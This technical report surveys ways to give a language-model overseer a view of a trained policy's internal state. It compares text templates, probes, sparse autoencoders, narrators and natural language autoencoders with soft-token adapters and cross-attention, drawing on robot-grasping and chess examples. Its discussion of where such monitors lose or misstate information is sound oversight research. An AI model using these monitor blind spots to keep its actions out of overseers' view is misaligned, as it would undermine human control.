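# Text or learned embeddings: how to show a policy's internal state to a language-model overseer

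## What the overseer needs and the two ways to supply it

In machine learning, a policy is a trained model that chooses actions from observations. For example, a chess network takes in a board and outputs a move, and a robot controller takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs motor commands. Some researchers now use a language model as an overseer, which judges what the policy does, flags it, or selects among the actions the policy proposes. The policy works in numbers and the overseer works in text, so they need an interface. A text interface describes the policy's state in ordinary words and figures and puts the description in the prompt. An embedding interface feeds the state into the language model as vectors, which are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Vectors may carry more information than text, which leaves things out and can be false, but they give a human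 auditor very little to check.

The two kinds of model can overlap. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which are built from a pretrained model of images and text. In the usual form, as described in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), the observation consists of an image, the robot's readings of its own body and a text prompt, and the output is a chunk of the next several actions. This report counts such a model as a policy because it outputs actions.

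### A bag of chips

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm is told to pick up a bag of chips from a table without crushing the contents. The arm can safely pinch the bag at its top edge, but closing on the middle breaks the chips. The policy learned both grasps from 100 human demonstrations, 50 of each. The overseer must tell which grasp the arm is about to use.

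Whether the middle grasp is right depends on the instruction. When Wu and colleagues changed the instruction to holding the bag as securely as possible, the middle grasp became the right one. This is probably the best reason to use a language model as the overseer. The standard for a good action is given in words and can change from one run to the next, but a classifier keeps applying the one standard it learned.

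The simplest overseer would only watch the robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) answers questions about the robot's progress from video, without access to the policy's internal state. In the chips example, this monitor would detect the damage only after the bag was crushed. A vision-language model can also misread what the camera shows. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the actual camera frames of a middle grasp, and it described a grasp at the edge. Newer models may well be more accurate.

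An overseer with better vision would still not know why the policy failed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. From outside, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or decided too early to close, and an engineer would repair the two faults differently.

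### Three things that go by the name of "state"

Between its input and its output a network computes layer upon layer of intermediate numbers. These are its activations, or latents, and together they make up its internal state. Papers on overseers use "the policy's state" more loosely than that, for three different things. (Reinforcement learning adds a further use, in which "state" means the situation in the world, such as where the bag lies.)

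Sometimes "internal state" means the policy's outputs. For a chess engine, these are its preferred move, the probability it gives to each alternative, and a value estimate, which is a number for how good the position is. For the arm, the output is a 64-step plan, and each step specifies the gripper's position, orientation and opening width. The arm's policy has no value estimate because it only imitates demonstrations. Outputs are easy to obtain and show what the policy has selected. But they contain little information about how the policy produced them, and 64 gripper poses are hard for a language model to interpret, even when printed as text.

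The hidden activations are the internal state in the strict sense. Ahmed and colleagues read activations from layers near the middle of a robot policy, where each image patch, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action has its own vector. One would look at these to tell a misjudged bowl from an early decision. But activations contain only what the policy represents. A policy that learned by imitation may not represent broken chips at all, in which case no method of reading its activations will find a warning about them.

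Wu and colleagues instead used the predictions of a world model, a separate network that they trained on recorded runs of the robot, both good and bad. It takes the current camera view and a candidate plan and predicts, in its own numerical code, the sequence of states that would follow if the arm carried out the plan. The overseer does not see the policy's own activations. A world model can predict a crushed bag even if the policy does not represent crushing. But the overseer inherits the world model's mistakes, and the world model contains no information about why the policy proposed the plan, so it could not distinguish an accident from a deliberate squeeze.

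The main studies used different kinds of information. Ahmed and colleagues worked from hidden activations. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) supplied a chess engine's outputs as text and its hidden activations as vectors. Wu and colleagues supplied world-model predictions. A good result with predicted outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a language model can make sense of a policy's activations, and the reverse holds too.

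### How vectors get into a language model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token an ID number. The model looks up a vector for each ID, often thousands of numbers long, called the token's embedding. Training makes the distances between embeddings meaningful. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes, for example, that synonyms end up close together. After the lookup, the model computes only with vectors.

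The embedding interface relies on the model's ability to process vectors that don't come from its vocabulary. Engineers put these vectors, called soft tokens, in the input where word embeddings would otherwise go. A soft token need not match any word's embedding, or even lie near one. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes the combined input as a concatenation $[R; S]$, where $R$ is the text's $L$ embeddings of width $d$ and $S$ is $N$ vectors of the same width from another source. The model processes both with the same attention mechanism.

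An overseer's other source is an adapter, a small trained network that turns the policy's state into soft tokens. The adapter has to resize the state, because a policy's activations rarely have the width that the language model expects. In the chess study, it turns 1,024 numbers into 32 soft tokens. Making the activations usable is harder. A language model can't make use of a raw activation from a robot controller until training has adjusted the adapter, and often the language model as well, so that the soft tokens have a useful effect on what the model writes.

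### Three layouts

One way is to translate the policy's state into text. Just before a robot arm grasps a bag of chips, for example, a program reads the state and describes it using a fixed template or a model trained to describe the state. The description might be "gripper closing next: yes; gripper at the edge of the bag: no". This text goes into the prompt next to the instruction, and the language model answers with a verdict, such as to stop the arm.

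Ahmed and colleagues built the first half of this. They split the policy's activations into features, named the features that reliably correlated with a recorded fact, and gave a language model a written list of when each named feature was active. In their system, a simple linear formula raises the alarm, and the language model only puts the diagnosis into words.

When the overseer receives the policy's state as text, a person can later read everything it received and compare it with the video. But the transcript won't show anything the translation dropped. If the template has no line for where the gripper will close on a bag of chips, the transcript will look complete even though the overseer lacked the information it needed to keep the chips from breaking.

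**State to soft tokens to verdict.** Here the adapter replaces the translator. It maps the state to soft tokens, a program inserts them into reserved positions in the prompt, and the language model answers directly. Wu and colleagues built a version of this for comparison by fine-tuning a language model to take the predicted outcomes of six candidate plans and list the acceptable ones by number.

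Someone who reviews the transcript later finds the instruction, the answer, and between them a block of numbers with no key for interpreting them. If the overseer let a middle grasp through, the reviewer cannot tell from the transcript whether the state never contained the relevant information, the adapter lost it, or the language model had it but didn't use it.

The chess system is a hybrid whose language model receives both the engine's written summary and the soft tokens. The model also reasons in writing before it answers. People can read the summary and the reasoning, but these don't show how much the answer depended on the unreadable soft tokens.

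The overseer can also judge from a narration, which is a trained model's written description of the policy's state or expected outcome. Wu and colleagues' main system works this way. For each candidate plan, the adapter turns the world model's predictions into soft tokens for the language model, which writes a sentence on what the arm will do, such as take the bag by the middle. In a second query, the same language model receives the instruction and the six narrations, without any vectors, and is asked for the best plan.

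The judging step works from the sentences, so a person can later read what the choice was based on and check the narration of the chosen plan against what the arm did. This makes the narration more useful than an explanation a model writes after the fact.

The step from vectors to sentence remains opaque. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a model that describes another model's activations in words may memorise superficial correspondences instead of extracting what the activations contain if its training data is too limited or too uniform. The warning concerns language models, but the problem seems at least as serious for a robot. Wu and colleagues had a few hundred recorded runs per task, and a grasp at a bag has only a handful of outcomes worth describing, so a describer could produce fluent and often correct narrations from fairly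 crude cues.

### Where the two interfaces come from

The text interface developed largely in work on chess. According to Harini and colleagues, Zang and colleagues in 2019 and Lee and colleagues in 2022 fine-tuned language models on written descriptions of an engine's moves and value estimates, and later systems let the language model call the engine as a tool and work from its written reply. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, applied the approach to control policies, using five language-model agents to answer a user's questions about why a policy acted as it did. Soft tokens have a separate origin, which *Progressive Cramming* (2026) traces to 2021, when Li and Liang, and then Lester and colleagues, trained free-floating input vectors to steer a language model whose weights stayed fixed. By 2023 researchers were projecting the output of image encoders into language models,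 and the PaLM-E project did the same with a robot's sensor data. Harini and colleagues modelled their adapter on the image projectors, but they say it differs from PaLM-E because it injects another trained agent's internal representations of its observations rather than raw observations. In related work, the model being examined is itself a language model. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, describes models that take a language model's activations as input and answer free-form questions about them. The methods from this work are worth borrowing, although a chess network or an arm controller did not learn its representations from text.

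### What the experiments test

Most experiments on these interfaces test whether the language model does some job better, and few test whether it catches a policy that misbehaves. The six chess tasks include imitating human players, rating puzzles and writing commentary, and the engine is reliable in all of them. Wu and colleagues mainly counted how often the robot completed its task in the way the user wanted. A smaller test in their appendix, on 20 recorded runs per task, asked the overseer to judge single plans as good or bad. Ahmed and colleagues studied failure detection in more depth, but their failures are accidents such as missed grasps, and the language model is not the detector. The middle grasp comes closest to misbehaviour, because the policy does it competently and the user does not want it, but nobody in these studies trained a policy to do harm or to hide it.

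The chess study's results may not carry over to oversight, partly because an adapter learns to pass on whatever improves its training score. An adapter trained for chess commentary gets no reward for passing on a sign of trouble that doesn't affect the commentary.

The other reason is that when failures are rare, even a fairly accurate overseer can raise mostly false alarms. Errors matter less when selecting the best of six plans, since one of them usually has to go ahead anyway. Suppose instead that 10 grasps in 1,000 would crush the bag, and that an overseer catches nine of those but wrongly stops a tenth of the good ones. It is right 90% of the time, which would look strong on most of the tasks above, but it stops 99 good grasps, or eleven false alarms for every real one.

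## Turning a policy's internal state into text

The text that the overseer reads can come from a fixed program, a set of small named detectors, a language model trained on human descriptions, or a language model trained to write descriptions that a second model can turn back into activations. Each of these relies on more training than the one before. More training widens the range of things the text can describe but makes it harder to trace a sentence back to the numbers behind it.

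### Templates

A template is a form with blanks that a program fills in from the policy's outputs, so the translation involves no training. Harini and colleagues used one in chess. When their language model queries the engine about a position, the engine evaluates the result of each legal move once. A program then prints moves, each with the probability the network gives it before any deeper search and a value estimate. A printout might begin "Nc2: P=0.34, +0.12; e4: P=0.21, +0.08".

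A typical printout lists only the engine's top moves, leaving out the probabilities of the other legal moves and how the value changes along different continuations. It also omits king safety and how well the pieces work together, although interpretability researchers have found representations of both in the hidden layers of chess engines. The program prints the same kind of summary whatever the language model is trying to work out.

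For the arm's 64-step plan, a template could print:

> Steps 1–40: gripper moves forward 22 cm and down 15 cm, fully open. Steps 41–52: gripper closes from 8 cm to 1 cm. Steps 53–64: gripper rises 10 cm.

The overseer can't tell from this whether the chips will break, because the plan doesn't include the bag. To print "closing on the middle of the bag", the program needs the bag's position from another source, such as an object detector running on the camera image. Any detector error then appears in the text as fact. With that line added, a template would probably do very well on this task, but a template written for bags of chips won't have the right line for a different object.

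### Probes and named features

To describe more than the outputs, a translator has to work from the activations. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts one chosen fact. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted probes of the form

$$\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$$

where $x$ is the average of all the token vectors at one layer and $\hat{\xi}$ is the predicted fact. They ran recorded inputs through the policy up to that layer, saved the averages, and chose $W$ and $b$ to minimise the prediction error. For the chips, an engineer would do the same with runs labelled as edge grasps or middle grasps. The finished probe costs almost nothing to run.

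Across four robot policies, Buurmeijer and colleagues could generally recover facts about the robot's present state better than facts about its actions, which is a drawback for an overseer that has to anticipate what the robot will do. They also note that the eventual type of grasp may not be distinguishable early in a run. A probe will still output a number then, so the text should give the probability along with the label.

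In an earlier example from chess, *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave such readings to GPT-4o so that it could comment on moves. They used an older chess program, Stockfish 8, to score 200,000 positions on concepts such as king safety. For each concept, they took the top 5% of positions as positive examples and the bottom 5% as negative ones. They then ran these positions through a neural chess network and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the last layer before its outputs. The classifier gives every new position a score for that concept.

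A full list of scores would be long and mostly irrelevant, so the system compares the scores before and after a move and directs the language model to the concepts whose scores changed most. The same method might work for a robot arm, by comparing the state before and after the gripper starts to close.

Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness averaged 0.43 when GPT-4o received only the engine's evaluation and 0.60 when it also received the concepts, close to the 0.62 for human comments. But the comments misjudged how good the move or position was no less often with the concepts (34%) than without them (30%). An overseer needs to focus on the right subject and judge it well, and the concepts seem to have helped GPT-4o more with focus than with judgement.

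This recipe relies on Stockfish to label thousands of positions automatically. For a robot, the labels must come from a simulator, sensors or people. Another limitation is that probes detect only what someone chose to look for.

A sparse autoencoder removes the second restriction. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary, and nobody decides in advance what the features stand for. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) turns an activation of 4,096 numbers from the robot policy OpenVLA into a code of 32,768 features, of which about 64 are active at a time.

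These features don't come with names. In a language model, researchers can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most or by checking which words it makes more likely. A feature in a robot policy may only shift a motor command in some direction, and that effect has no corresponding word. Testing a guessed name is also slow, because researchers have to run the robot through the task, and a change in a single action could be noise.

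Jin and colleagues therefore tied features to physical events. They reduced each path of the gripper to the fewest moments from which straight lines could redraw it within a set error. They grouped these keyframes by what the camera showed, the pose of the robot and how far the run had got. Then they scored every feature by how closely its activation around a keyframe resembled a spike, a step up or a step down. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model also looked at sample frames and gave each group a short phrase and a phase label, such as approach, contact or release. From a list like that, the overseer of the chips task might read:

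> Active: approach to object, gripper closing. Rising: contact with middle of bag. Inactive: lift, release.

The names in such a list describe the events that the features matched, and Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of the individual features remains unclear. Switching off the features that best matched events, one at a time, cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off random features made no real difference, so the matched features matter to the policy. But success fell about as much on other tasks as on the tasks the features had been matched to. A feature labelled "contact with middle of bag" might well be active in any grasp.

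The method can also miss events an overseer cares about. Its keyframes come only from the gripper's motion, so an object that slips in the grip produces no event if the arm moves as before. Chips that break inside the bag might not produce one either. Jin and colleagues also discard any event that occurs in fewer than half the runs of a task. That suits a study of how a policy usually works, but much of what an overseer needs to catch is rare. If the arm took the bag by the middle in one run out of ten, the method would either merge those grasps with the edge grasps or drop them.

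### Narrators trained on human descriptions

A list of active features leaves the overseer to work out what is going on. A narrator writes it out. To train one, people describe recorded runs in their own words, and a model learns to produce those descriptions from the recorded state. For the chips it might write:

> The gripper will come down over the middle of the bag and squeeze it.

The overseer can compare that sentence directly with an instruction not to crush the contents. But people write the training descriptions by watching the arm, so the narrator learns to produce the descriptions an onlooker would give. An onlooker can't see that the policy has misjudged where the bag is, so the narrator isn't trained to report that error, even when the activations contain the information.

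Another drawback of imitating people is that a narrator can stay correct by saying little. "The arm picks up the bag," for example, is true of both grasps. Kim, Goh and colleagues compared their chess commentary system with a 2018 model by Jhamtani and colleagues, which had learned to comment on moves from an online chess forum. The 2018 model worked from the moves and had no access to a chess network's activations. Judges rated its comments about as correct as human ones (0.63 against 0.62), but gave them 0.15 for completeness, half the score of the human comments. Its comments averaged nine words, while the human ones averaged about sixteen.

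Narrators can also take activations as input. Harini and colleagues trained their chess adapter partly on requests for a brief description of the position, and the language model received the board only through the engine's activations. One sample answer mentions an exposed king and an extra pawn. The narrator in Wu and colleagues' robot system uses a world model's predictions instead.

### Natural language autoencoders

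A natural language autoencoder tests a description of an activation by giving it to a second model, which has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The method therefore needs no human descriptions of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed it for reading language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

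The two parts are a describer and a reconstructor, and both begin as copies of the language model under study. The describer's prompt contains a fixed instruction to explain a vector, along with the activation itself, multiplied by a constant and inserted as a soft token. The describer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor receives only these snippets. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a small learned map turns its last vector into an estimate of the original activation.

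An unmodified copy of the model is useless as a describer because it has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise each shortened text by listing the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the describer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

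Reinforcement learning takes over from there. For an activation $h$, the describer writes a description $z$, which earns the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. In the versions for open models, the describer writes a group of descriptions for each activation, and those that lead to a closer guess than the rest become more likely. In the same step, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions to improve its guesses. Nothing in this reward asks for readable text. A further penalty holds the describer near the kind of text it wrote before, and the warm start helps too. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

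The researchers rescale all activations to the same length before training. If the guess is rescaled too, the reward simplifies to $-2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the guess (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). The reward ranges from 0 for a perfect match to −4 when the guess points the opposite way.

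A squared error means little on its own, so both papers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

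Suppose that the arm's activations had only two numbers. The first is 3 when the arm is high and −3 when it is low. The second is 1 when the arm is going for the middle of the bag and −1 when it is going for the edge. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0), and every activation lies at a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from it. A describer that reports only the height lets the reconstructor recover the first number, and its best guess for the second is 0. The squared error is 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A describer that reports only the grasp leaves an error of 9 and gets an FVE of 0.1. Training would favour the report on the height, which the overseer could have got from the camera, over the report that would save the chips. (The rescaled reward gives the same order, about −0.10 against −1.37.)

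Describing the difference between two activations might avoid this problem. Subtracting the activation for an edge grasp from the activation for a middle grasp at the same height would remove the height. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried this kind of arithmetic on language-model activations, using word puzzles such as king minus man plus woman. At the most informative position, the describer named the expected word in 80% to 87% of its descriptions, although it had never been trained on combined activations.

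A reconstruction can have a very high FVE and still lose what a policy acts on. Jin and colleagues ran OpenVLA with its activations replaced by reconstructions from their sparse autoencoder. At layer 16, the policy failed every run even though the FVE was 0.999. With another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, success stayed above 95%. These tests didn't involve text, but a text description with an FVE of 0.7 loses far more of the activation than these reconstructions did.

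For the chips, the overseer might read something like this:

> The descent is nearly complete and the gripper is open. It will start to close within a few steps. The aim point is near the centre of a soft object. The object's estimated position is slightly left of its true position.

The last snippet shows why the method would appeal to an overseer, but it includes information that an activation could not contain. The policy has no access to the bag's true position, so an activation could at most contain the policy's estimate of that position. Finding the error would require comparing the estimate with a separate measurement. The description may also contain invented details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found at a substantial rate.

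All this takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning on a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. After training, the describer still writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out large-scale monitoring of a model in training for that reason. A robot policy produces many vectors at every layer, every time it plans. An overseer could get descriptions of only a few of them, perhaps one just before the gripper closes.

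### What a policy that reads no text would need

The autoencoders in both papers describe language models: four Claude models, and four open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Any estimate of how well the method would work on a chess network or an arm controller therefore rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

The first obstacle is that the policy can't write, so the describer can't be a copy of it. A separate language model would have to write the descriptions, with an adapter to bring the activations to the right width, and the reconstructor would need an output layer that matches the policy. A copy of the target already shares the target's way of representing things, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that models have some latent ability to put their own activations into words. A separate language model would start without either advantage in describing a controller's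 activations.

The warm start therefore has to do more, but it is also the step that suits a robot least. It relies on summaries of the preceding text, which a policy of this kind doesn't have. Engineers could substitute captions of the camera frames, simulator readings, or phrases for events like those of Jin and colleagues, and for a chess network they could use written commentary. All of these describe the scene but not how the policy represents it. The original summaries had the same fault, but a summary of a text covers much of the information available to a language model. A caption such as "robot arm above a bag of chips" omits the distances and angles that a controller needs. It would probably help to ask the captioner for the information needed to choose the controller's next movement, much as Anthropic's prompt asked about predicting the next words. The choice of text matters beyond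 the warm start because the style of the original summaries persisted throughout later training.

Getting enough varied training data could be the hardest part for the robot arm. Language models can process any amount of varied text, and Harini and colleagues had five million chess positions to train on. With only a few hundred similar robot runs, the describer and reconstructor could converge on one stock phrase for each situation. Reconstruction would then be good even though the phrases might not mean what they appear to mean.

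Vision-language-action policies are built from models that handle text, so an autoencoder trained for the base model may also work on the policy. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder still worked on lightly retrained versions of its original model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest of the four. Learning to output motor commands probably changes a model much more. But where an autoencoder for the base model already exists, measuring its FVE on the robot policy's activations would be an easy first test.

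### Choosing the notation

Whichever translator writes the text, the notation affects how much the language model can do with it. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of writing the same chess position. The standard compact notation, FEN, turns each row of the board into a short code, so a row with only a black king on its fifth square becomes "4k3". The other notation draws the board as a grid of characters, and the same row becomes "....k...". A program can convert one into the other without losing information.

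When the language model Qwen3-8B had to give the chess position after a move, its accuracy was 47.4% with the drawn board and 3.9% with FEN, a compact chess notation. Given FEN, it frequently drew the board for itself before it started to reason. The gap was smaller in larger models but still substantial, and it remained after fine-tuning on the task, when the best scores for reproducing the whole board exactly were 93.4% with the drawn board and 61.3% with FEN. Teaching the model to convert FEN into a drawing, work on that, and convert the result back raised the FEN score to 91.2%. An engineer who must use an awkward notation can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by having the overseer rewrite the state first.

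When fine-tuned only to pick the best move, however, Qwen3-8B found it in 18.1% of positions with either notation. The notation's effect on written commentary fell in between, with 44.0% of the model's claims accurate when it worked from the drawn board and 33.7% from FEN. The notation seems to matter most when the language model has to track where things are. Much of an overseer's work on the chips requires this, because it has to work out where the gripper is relative to the bag.

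The engineer could show the overseer the arm's plan as 64 rows of coordinates, a small top view drawn in characters, or distances from the edge of the bag written in words. Kim, Sheng and colleagues chose their notation by trying two on an easier task with known answers, and the same approach would work here. The engineer could take recorded plans and ask the overseer at which step the gripper closes and how far it is from the top edge at that step. If the answers are wrong even though the text contains the numbers, the problem is the notation, and a better probe or narrator won't help.

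## Projecting the state into the language model's input

An embedding interface skips the description and relies on an adapter. As a function, the adapter is

$$H: \mathbb{R}^{d} \to \mathbb{R}^{k \times e}$$

where $d$ is the number of activations going in, $k$ is the number of soft tokens coming out, and $e$ is the width of the language model's word embeddings. In the largest chess system that Harini and colleagues built, $d$ is 1,024, $k$ is 32 and $e$ is 5,120, so the adapter turns 1,024 numbers into 163,840. This adds no information, because every output depends on the same 1,024 inputs. It only changes the form.

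A program first reserves space in the prompt for the soft tokens by writing a special marker token followed by 32 placeholders. The language model's software looks up an embedding for every token as usual. The program then replaces the 32 placeholder embeddings with the adapter's output, and the language model runs on the result. In the chips example, the prompt might contain the instruction not to crush the contents, then the 32 soft tokens, then the question of whether the arm should continue.

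A set of soft tokens describes the state at a single moment. When the chess system's language model tries out a move in the middle of its reasoning, the program runs the engine on the new position and inserts 32 new soft tokens. Harini and colleagues write in one passage that every change to the board produces new soft tokens, but in another that only a query to the engine does. The difference would matter for a robot, because an overseer that gets new soft tokens only on request can keep judging from an old state.

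### Training the chess adapter

Harini and colleagues call their adapter LatentBridge. It is a three-layer network that takes its input from layer 14 of 15 in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural chess engine. Training has two stages, and the engine's weights stay fixed in both.

In stage 1 the language model's weights stay fixed too, so only the adapter learns. Harini and colleagues took about 5 million positions from online games, ran the engine once on each, and recorded its activations, its preferred move and its evaluation. A training example combines a position's soft tokens with a question in words, which asks for the evaluation, the best line of play, some legal moves or a short description. The adapter learns to minimise the average of

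$$-\log p(\text{answer} \mid H(h), \text{question})$$

where $h$ is the activation and $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to the correct answer. The error signal travels backwards through the language model, without changing it, until it reaches the adapter. The engine supplies most of the answers, which makes the examples very cheap.

In stage 2 the adapter and the language model train together by reinforcement learning, on about 850,000 examples of the tasks themselves. For each prompt the language model writes eight complete attempts, and each attempt gets a score $R$. The words of an attempt then become more or less likely according to its advantage,

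$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. An attempt that scores 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an advantage of +1.5. The soft tokens don't count among the words to make more likely, because the language model didn't write them. But the words that follow depend on them, so the adapter still learns.

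If all eight attempts score zero, there is nothing to learn from because none is better than the others. Harini and colleagues had this problem when they gave credit only for naming the exact move a human had played. Training collapsed until they gave partial credit for near misses. An overseer rewarded only for catching rare crushed bags could well have the same problem.

Harini and colleagues report that when they skipped stage 1, training was unstable for the first 40% of stage 2. They give no figures or explanation, but the likely cause is that an untrained adapter puts 32 arbitrary vectors into the prompt, which disturb everything the language model writes after them. Reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt, which doesn't show whether the soft tokens or the reasoning was at fault, and the language model's weights are changing at the same time. In stage 1, by contrast,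 the adapter gets a correction for every word of the answer, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

Even with word-by-word corrections, an adapter can take a long time to produce usable soft tokens. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to language models whose weights stayed fixed. With the language model Qwen3-14B, the training loss stayed on a plateau for 650 to 1,230 steps, depending on the set-up, then fell sharply within about 50 steps. The adapter was already passing on useful information during the plateau, since removing the image made the loss far worse. Lee and colleagues think it had not yet put the information into a form the language model could interpret. An engineer who stopped training during the plateau would wrongly conclude that the adapter had learned all it could.

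### Which layer and how many soft tokens

Harini and colleagues chose layer 14 by running stage 1, which takes little compute, on every layer in turn and comparing the loss on positions held back from training. They also trained linear probes at each layer. The probe at layer 1 identified the best move two half-moves ahead in 10% of positions. Accuracy was 92% at layer 12, 89% at layer 14 and 82% at the final layer, which computes the engine's outputs. Probes at layers 12 to 14 did about equally well on all four facts tested, so the choice among these layers probably matters little.

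The stage 1 loss mostly favours layers that encode the engine's next move. For the robot arm, the same test would favour a layer where the upcoming grasp is easy to read. If the overseer also needs the policy's estimate of the bag's position, an earlier layer could be better, and the engineer should test for that separately.

Harini and colleagues retrained the whole system with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 soft tokens. The average score with 4 soft tokens was 79% of the score with 32, and with 16 it was 96%. Using 64 gave no gain over 32. Extra soft tokens probably help by making the information easier to use, because the language model can attend to different soft tokens for different aspects of the position. They aren't needed to fit the information in, since a single soft token has 5,120 numbers, which is more than enough room for the 1,024 activations.

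### Cross-attention

Soft tokens enter the language model once, at its input. With cross-attention, the language model draws on the policy's state inside its layers instead. In ordinary attention, each position in the text computes a query, compares it with a key from each earlier position, and takes in a weighted mix of those positions' values. In cross-attention the keys and values come from another network. An extra block between two layers of the language model makes the update

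$$x \leftarrow x + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttention}(x, s)$$

where $x$ is the language model's vector at some position in the text and $s$ is the other network's state. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so an untrained block changes nothing. Its influence grows only as training finds a use for it, which avoids the disturbance that an untrained adapter causes.

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) uses this design for QUEEN, a chess model with 4 billion parameters that recommends a move and explains it. QUEEN adds 16 cross-attention blocks to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. The first blocks draw on the early layers of a Leela chess network and the later blocks on its later layers, which avoids having to choose a single layer. The language model can use the chess network's state again at every word it writes, and the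 state takes up no room in the prompt.

At first only the new blocks learn, along with new word embeddings for the squares and pieces. They learn from questions about a position, which a program both writes and answers, in four steps of rising difficulty:

1. what stands where, such as which pieces are on the g-file
2. what the pieces can do, such as which of them can give check
3. what stands where after a given series of up to eight moves
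4. what the pieces can do after such a series

Each step mixes in some earlier questions so that the model doesn't forget them. By the end, the model correctly answered over 99.9% of questions about where pieces are, now or later, and 96% of the hardest kind. For the robot arm, the equivalent questions might be where the gripper is, whether it can reach the top edge of the bag, where it will be 20 steps into the plan, and what it will be touching at that point. As with the labels for probes, a simulator or sensors would have to supply the answers.

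This curriculum was essential. Bhaskar and colleagues next trained the model on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model. After that, its first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 1.3% for a version that had skipped the questions. The set-up differs from LatentBridge, but the result is much better evidence for a separate alignment stage than the instability that Harini and colleagues mention.

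The explanations then improved over seven rounds. In each round, the model explains a position, names three promising moves, and explains the position that each move leads to. Another language model, instructed not to add anything, merges these three later explanations into a new explanation of the original position. The new explanation becomes training data if Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, rates its line of play above the old explanation's at the point where the two first differ. This is a verbal version of a standard game-playing calculation, which works out a position's value from the values of the positions that follow it.

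QUEEN's estimated Elo, a rating of playing strength, rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same online scale. Each estimate is based on only 32 games, and the rating fell by about 100 points in the fifth round before it recovered. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't essential. When a program wrote the first explanations from templates instead, the model started higher, at 2115, and was still ahead after three rounds.

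QUEEN explains the move it recommends, which may not be the move Leela would choose. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it picked a different move from Leela 54% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't just copy the chess network, which is good in a chess teacher. But an overseer has to report what the policy is about to do, and they did not test whether QUEEN's text describes Leela's reasons. QUEEN's explanations are also weaker than its play. A language-model judge scored their use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filter in each round checks the moves but not the wording, so an invented motif can pass from one round to the next.

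### What QUEEN says about text and embeddings

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version without the chess network. It received a written list of the pieces and their squares, went through the same question curriculum, and avoided a serious mistake in only 9.7% of the puzzles. The list included none of Leela's preferred moves or evaluations, so this version lacked Leela's analysis as well as the embeddings. The result shows that a small language model plays much better with help from a strong chess network, but it doesn't show whether embeddings work better than text. A fair test of that would give the text version a written summary of what Leela computed, which is the comparison that Harini and colleagues made.

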